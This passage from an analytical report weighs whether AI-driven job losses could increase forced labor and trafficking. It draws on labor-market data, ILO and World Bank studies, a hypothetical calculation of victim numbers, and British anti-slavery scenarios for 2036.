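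However, women who go illegally lose much of their protection. They cannot easily complain to the authorities, and an employer can threaten to report them. Friebel and Guriev's model also implies that making a migrant's job illegal gives her broker more power to enforce her debt. No one appears to have tested the effects of such a ban during an economic shock. It would probably do the most harm then, because more families would need money from abroad and only illegal brokers could offer jobs in the banned countries.

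## When AI job losses would raise forced labor, and when they would not

By late 2026, AI had probably made office jobs harder to get in some countries, but researchers had not found that it caused large-scale job losses. No study or documented case yet seems to link a job lost to AI with forced labor or trafficking.

That is only mildly reassuring, because cases could appear many months after layoffs and investigators might never connect the two. Any prediction therefore has to rest on what happened after other shocks, and on whether AI would create similar conditions.

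### Who is losing work so far

The clearest change is in the United States. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The country now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer workers rather than from layoffs.

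Employment in finance, information and professional services has been falling since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026). AI is only one possible cause. *1 big thing* also mentions higher interest rates and companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. ChatGPT had only just come out in late 2022, so something else probably started the decline. Entry-level job postings are better evidence that AI played a role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed.

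Studies of individual workers have produced conflicting results. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, an ILO brief by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), reviews the research up to May 2026. One American study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but critics say the decline began before ChatGPT and coincided with rising interest rates. Danish records, which cover the whole labor market, show almost no effect on earnings, hours or jobs, but they end in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then.

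Freelancers seem to have been affected sooner. Demand for routine writing and translation on online platforms fell significantly after generative AI spread. The losses may be few, but freelancers rarely have severance pay or unemployment insurance.

The Philippine outsourcing industry grew by 3.7% in 2025, to about 1.9 million workers, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. Contact centers and related services added about 60,000 of the new jobs. Many people had expected outsourcing to be among the first industries to shrink because of AI, but an industry association credits AI with helping to create new kinds of work (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). That may be true, but the association has an interest in saying so, and the industry might have grown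 faster without AI.

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes job growth that is already slowing while export revenue keeps rising. AI could explain that pattern, but American politicians also want to curb offshore call centers, and clients may be postponing expansion in case new rules pass. *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (The Star, 2026) covers this threat for both the Philippines and India.

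Automation has started to take over tasks that outsourcing workers once did in the Philippines and India, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). Workers can lose some of their tasks and still keep their jobs. A call-center agent may spend more time on difficult calls once software answers the simple ones, though the company may then need fewer agents.

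### What forecasters expect

In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, cited by Merola and colleagues, more than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

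Some forecasts are much larger. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to find a different kind of job over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. It also projects that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, so the 11 million should not be read as a forecast of lasting unemployment.

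The Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million, which would still be about 240,000 more than in 2025. Its leaders no longer treat headcount as the main goal and now emphasize AI skills and more specialized services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026).

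Poorer countries have less office work that AI could automate. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, and more than three times that share in rich countries. In a country with 50 million jobs, 4.5% is 2.25 million jobs. "At risk" means that software could do much of the work, so the figure is a rough upper limit on losses from automating today's tasks, not a prediction of layoffs.

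The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* similarly finds that young people with degrees face a higher risk of automation than those without, and that workers in low-income countries face a lower risk, according to the news site TechCentral. But 27.9% of young people in low-income countries are already out of work, education and training, so recruiters there can find job seekers even without AI job losses.

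### AI as a tool of employers and traffickers

Traffickers can use AI to write false job offers, and employers can use it to watch workers. Neither use depends on anyone losing a job to AI, so evidence of them does not show that AI job losses raise forced labor. Much of the writing on AI and trafficking is about these uses. The OSCE, a European security organization, treats the scam compounds of Southeast Asia as an early example of such use.

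In *Emerging Technology and Labour Exploitation*, a study by Britain's labor abuse agency, Pandya and Storm (2026) warn that an employer could use AI to identify workers who are unlikely to complain, or to forge time sheets and pay records. They mostly describe what is possible, with few confirmed cases of forced labor.

Automated hiring is harder to classify because AI can take away people's alternatives without taking over the work. Pandya and Storm report that screening software can reject people with irregular work histories and push them toward informal jobs. AI also creates jobs in which employers can abuse workers. In a 2026 report on future threats, Britain's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner cites accounts of severe conditions among people who label data for AI systems, many of them in Kenya, though severe conditions alone do not make this forced labor.

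### An income loss with no cushion

Job loss itself can lead to forced labor only if it first leaves people short of money. A dismissed American office worker can usually claim unemployment insurance and may have savings. A graduate who hasn't found a job generally cannot claim it, because eligibility depends on past work. The graduate's parents may be able to help, whereas a dismissed worker's whole family may depend on that worker.

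In poorer countries, a formal contract does not guarantee workers financial support when they lose their jobs. Most of the dismissed garment workers in LeBaron and colleagues' survey received no severance pay. Call center workers might do better because they earn more and can save, but those who support parents and siblings could run out of money quickly.

The support also has to last, as the Brazilian evidence on unemployment insurance showed. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that only about one in seven American workers who have to change occupations could do so with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. If those estimates are roughly right, a few months of benefits would often end well before a displaced worker qualified for a new occupation.

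### Recruiters and loans within reach

A laid-off accountant in Ohio is unlikely to meet a broker who offers to lend her the fare to a job abroad. Someone who loses a call center job in Manila could easily find a recruiter, because many Filipinos already work overseas. The greatest danger comes from recruiters outside the official system, such as those working for scam compounds.

More job seekers would also let brokers charge more. The Commissioner's report describes Bangladeshis who sought work in Malaysia through an official program. Some had paid more than five times the legal limit on fees. Suppose a broker has 100 places and 150 applicants who can each raise $1,000. If layoffs bring in another 100 applicants, the broker can fill the places with people willing to borrow $2,000. The same number of people would go abroad, but each would owe more.

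Exploiters do not always need to move people across a border. British nationals are now the largest national group among suspected victims in Britain, partly because gangs coerce children and young people into carrying drugs. As in the Mexican towns where factory closures led to more violence, the effect of job losses may depend largely on who was already recruiting nearby.

### Demand for work that employers can coerce

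In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, worse alternatives for workers lead to more coercion only if employers still value what those workers produce. Generative AI could create both conditions, because it mainly replaces office tasks, while farms, care homes and building sites still need workers.

Britain, for example, needs 440,000 more care workers by one projection, according to the Commissioner. The Royal College of Nursing received 134 complaints of exploitation from migrant care workers, up from 22 in 2021. Some employers had demanded large sums to let workers leave, threatened them with deportation or kept their passports. Complaints may have risen partly because Britain recruited more care workers from abroad, but these practices can turn a bad job into forced labor.

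In the United States, Levanon (2026), in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, listed a shortage of blue-collar workers alongside the first losses of office jobs to AI. Desperate workers and eager employers are a dangerous combination, but these two trends may not produce it, because the people losing office jobs may never deal with the employers who are short of workers. A laid-off analyst with savings and the legal right to work anywhere can refuse or quit a farm job. A migrant whose visa depends on the farmer may face more pressure because labor is scarce, even if AI has not affected her.

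If AI caused a general slump, employers would also need fewer people for coerced work, so the effect of job losses on forced labor would be much less certain, as it was during the pandemic.

### Weak enforcement

Layoffs can weaken enforcement if a town or country depends on taxes from the shrinking industry. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model suggests that weaker enforcement deserves as much attention as the layoffs themselves.

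Enforcement can also weaken for reasons unrelated to job losses, as in Britain. The Home Office has announced it will withdraw dedicated police funding for modern slavery. A 2025 Middlesex University study, cited by the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, found that fewer than half of local authorities had comprehensive training on modern slavery. If AI then caused layoffs, the authorities would already be having trouble finding victims.

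Referrals of possible victims rose by 22% in 2025, to a record 23,411. The Commissioner writes that better detection does not fully explain the rise. That may be right, but the number of referrals alone is not enough to show it, because referrals can rise with better detection even if the number of victims does not. Recorded cases would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of AI layoffs.

### Many countries at once

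When one country loses jobs, its people can look for work in other countries, and relatives abroad can send money home. A worldwide shock removes some of that help, as the pandemic did for many Uzbek families.

Companies everywhere can buy the same AI systems, so office workers in many countries could lose jobs within a short period. Rich countries, where many migrants work, have a larger share of jobs at risk. But many migrants do manual or care work that generative AI cannot do. A Filipino nurse in London might keep sending money home after her brother's call center closes, but a cousin who works as a clerk in Dubai might lose her job in the same year.

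The Gulf would be particularly important to watch because it relies heavily on migrants and the estimated rate of forced labor in the Arab States is already high. Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization warns AI could reshape labour markets* describes a scenario for the region in which rapid adoption of AI without enough social protection displaces many lower- and middle-skilled workers. Migrants among them might still owe money for the journey and have little time to find another employer before they had to leave. This scenario has no estimated probability, and in another, AI arrives gradually, with policies to support workers.

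Research on past shocks offers little guidance on when AI job losses would raise forced labor, because the World Bank and IOM's study of commodity prices leaves out the effect of worldwide slumps.

### When office workers take other people's jobs

Most people who lose office jobs will probably never be at serious risk of forced labor. But they could raise that risk for poorer people by taking jobs those people would otherwise have had.

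Suppose a call center agent in Manila loses her job to AI and becomes a hotel receptionist for less pay. The hotel would otherwise have hired a woman who finished secondary school, who now takes a cleaning job instead. The woman who would have gotten the cleaning job has no savings and accepts a job offer from a labor broker. She may end up in forced labor, though nobody would record AI as a cause.

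AI job losses could begin with fairly good jobs. A joint ILO and World Bank paper covering 135 countries concludes that clerical jobs in poorer countries have often given women and young people a path to decent work. Workers in these jobs are usually online already, so AI could replace them quickly. The benefits may come later, because many workers whom AI could make more productive lack reliable internet access.

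So far, the American evidence is against displaced office workers crowding out workers without degrees on a large scale. *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* (Guastella, 2026) cites a Burning Glass Institute analysis suggesting that workers without degrees may have their best job market in years. Their unemployment rate has moved closer to graduates'. If office workers were taking many of their jobs, we would expect their prospects to have worsened.

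However, the American working-age population has stopped growing, and immigration policy has reduced the supply of labor. The resulting shortage of workers could be hiding some crowding out. Poor workers would have less protection in a city where hundreds of people already apply for each cleaning job. McKinsey also expects more than 70% of the lost employment to be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, including retail and transport. People who lose those jobs would compete directly with poor workers.

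Office workers also create jobs by spending their wages. If 1,000 call center agents lost their jobs and one in five had employed a domestic worker, up to 200 domestic workers could lose their jobs too. These workers would probably have less saved than the agents and be less likely to get severance pay. A study that followed only the agents would leave out the domestic workers.

### Reasons forced labor might not rise

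Machines could replace coerced workers, as mechanical harvesters may do in Uzbekistan's cotton fields, rather than put more people at risk of coercion. Similar changes elsewhere could have a large effect, because nearly half of adults in private labor exploitation work in manufacturing, construction or agriculture. But automating those jobs would require robots or other machinery, not just software such as customer-service chatbots.

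Coercion can also keep labor so cheap that employers put off buying machines. Suppose a harvester costs $50,000 a season and replaces 100 pickers. It saves money if each picker costs more than $500 a season. A farmer who pays each picker $800 would buy it, while one who can force people to pick for $300 would not. Machines may therefore spread last in the places where they would free the most people from forced labor, unless governments also enforce the laws against it.

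Economic growth could pay for better protection. The World Bank believes that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. Making those improvements quickly would be difficult. According to the ILO paper, many of these countries will probably experience disruption before they see the benefits, so they might need unemployment insurance several years before faster growth could fund it. Governments with access to credit could borrow to cover the gap.

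New jobs might help more than cash. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI to create work in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. Sperling argues that tight labor markets give workers options, which is convincing for people who can change employers. In Thailand, where migrants often could not, labor shortages were associated with more reported abuse. A program that staffed care homes with migrants whose visas tied them to one employer could create both job openings and coercion.

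The present slowdown in hiring is also less dangerous than a sudden closure because fewer families lose an income they were relying on, and the losses do not all hit one town in the same month. Young people can stay with their parents, study longer or choose another occupation. If AI continues to affect employment mainly in this way, the risk will be lower than evidence from droughts and mass layoffs suggests.

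The exception may be job offers that target ambitious people, like the offers that led many survivors to scam compounds. A graduate who has spent a year applying for jobs could be the kind of person these recruiters want, even though she has never lost a job.

### An illustrative calculation

It is possible to get a rough sense of scale by multiplying the steps between losing a job and ending up in forced labor. Suppose AI displaces 1,000,000 people in a country. Half have no support, 5% of that half take a risky job away from home, and employers or recruiters force 10% of those migrants to work:

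1,000,000 × 50% × 5% × 10% = 2,500 people.

None of these numbers is an estimate for a real country. The table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed.

| What changes | Low value | People in forced labor | High value | People in forced labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People displaced | 200,000 | 500 | 5,000,000 | 12,500 |
| Share with no support | 20% | 1,000 | 80% | 4,000 |
| Share of these who take risky migration | 1% | 500 | 15% | 7,500 |
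| Share of those migrants who end up in forced labor | 2% | 500 | 20% | 5,000 |

If 1,000,000 people are displaced, using the low value for all three shares gives 40 victims, and using the high values gives 24,000. This 600-fold range does not include uncertainty about how many jobs AI will replace.

The share with no support is the easiest to estimate. A government could do this before any layoffs, using insurance records and household surveys, although it would also have to check whether people actually receive what they are owed. The share who migrate in risky ways is the least certain, because no study has followed people displaced by AI to see how many leave, who arranges the move and on what terms.

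The closest evidence on the last share is that 7% of migrant families in eastern Europe reported a victim and 17% of migrants around Bangkok were in forced labor. Neither figure applies directly to people who have just lost office jobs. Office workers might be better at checking a contract, or they might attract recruiters who can make more money from them.

If 1% of the unsupported group would have taken risky migration anyway, about 500 of the 2,500 victims would have been in forced labor without AI, so AI would add about 2,000. If the 2,500 entered forced labor over a year and each stayed six months, about 1,250 would be in forced labor at any one time.

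On the other hand, it leaves out people exploited near home and those whom displaced workers push out of their jobs. Suppose the million displaced workers take the jobs of another 150,000 poorer people. If 80% of these have no support, 10% of that group migrate in risky ways and 10% of those migrants end up in forced labor, that adds 1,200 victims. This indirect route could therefore matter a lot, even if far fewer people lose their jobs through it than directly to AI.

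A worldwide calculation that uses averages could also seriously understate the harm, because places with little support may also be where brokers find the most willing customers. Suppose half of the million live in a country where 10% lack support and 1% of those migrate in risky ways, and the other half live in a country where 90% lack support and 9% of those migrate in risky ways. The averages are still 50% and 5%, but the number of victims rises from 2,500 to 4,100, and 4,050 of them come from the second country.

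Under the original assumptions, adding 1% to the 27.6 million people in forced labor worldwide would still take about 110 million displaced workers, or roughly 3% of everyone in the world with a job, even if all the new victims were in forced labor at the same time. A vast worldwide increase from AI layoffs alone therefore looks unlikely in the near term, but this does not rule out a severe increase in particular towns or along particular migration routes.

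### Maplecroft's warning about Southeast Asia

In 2018, the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft warned that automation could lead to a surge in slavery in Southeast Asia. It expected robots to displace many low-skilled workers, especially in factories, and those workers to then compete for a shrinking supply of badly paid jobs. Workers without savings or social protection would have to accept worse treatment.

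Forced labor in the region took a new form soon afterward, in the scam compounds, but this does not confirm the forecast, because robots had little to do with where the compounds grew or whom they recruited. Many of the region's garment workers lost their jobs in 2020 because of the pandemic, not automation, and employers in Thailand have been short of workers.

These events don't refute the warning either, because it covered a period of about two decades. No comparable surveys show whether forced labor in the region's factories and farms has risen since 2018. The mechanism Maplecroft described is also plausible, and is close to the crowding out described above. The warning's weak point was the assumption that jobs machines could do would soon disappear and that few others would replace them. Forecasters can make the same mistake about AI, or the opposite one of assuming that software will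 spread slowly because factory robots did for a decade.

### Britain's scenarios for 2036

The research team for the Commissioner's 2026 report first searched for possible threats, then asked specialists and people with experience of exploitation to rate them in a two-round Delphi survey. In the second round, participants saw the combined results and could revise their answers. The team then used workshops to turn the most important and uncertain threats into five scenarios for Britain in 2036. More than 50 organizations contributed.

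The process produced a list of 21 threats. The use of AI to recruit victims is among those rated "very high" for impact, and economic pressure is rated "high". Job loss from AI is not listed as a separate threat. The closest point is a warning that sudden economic shocks could make many more people vulnerable and create new routes into exploitation.

The omission is only weak evidence. The ratings are participants' judgments, not measurements of probability. A Delphi survey encourages participants to agree, so it may leave out a danger that only a few of them have considered. Specialists in slavery also see in their daily work how traffickers use AI, but a layoff that happened two years before a case and contributed to it may never appear in the case file.

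The scenarios are more useful for testing policies. In all five, economic shocks make exploitation more likely just as institutions become less able to respond. Another shared pattern is that strict migration rules can push people toward smugglers, while systems that admit workers to fill shortages can leave them dependent on their employers. A British government could use both patterns to consider what would happen if AI eliminated office jobs, tax revenue fell and care homes still needed staff. If it responded by recruiting more migrants on visas tied to one employer, it could increase forced labor among people whose own jobs AI had not replaced.
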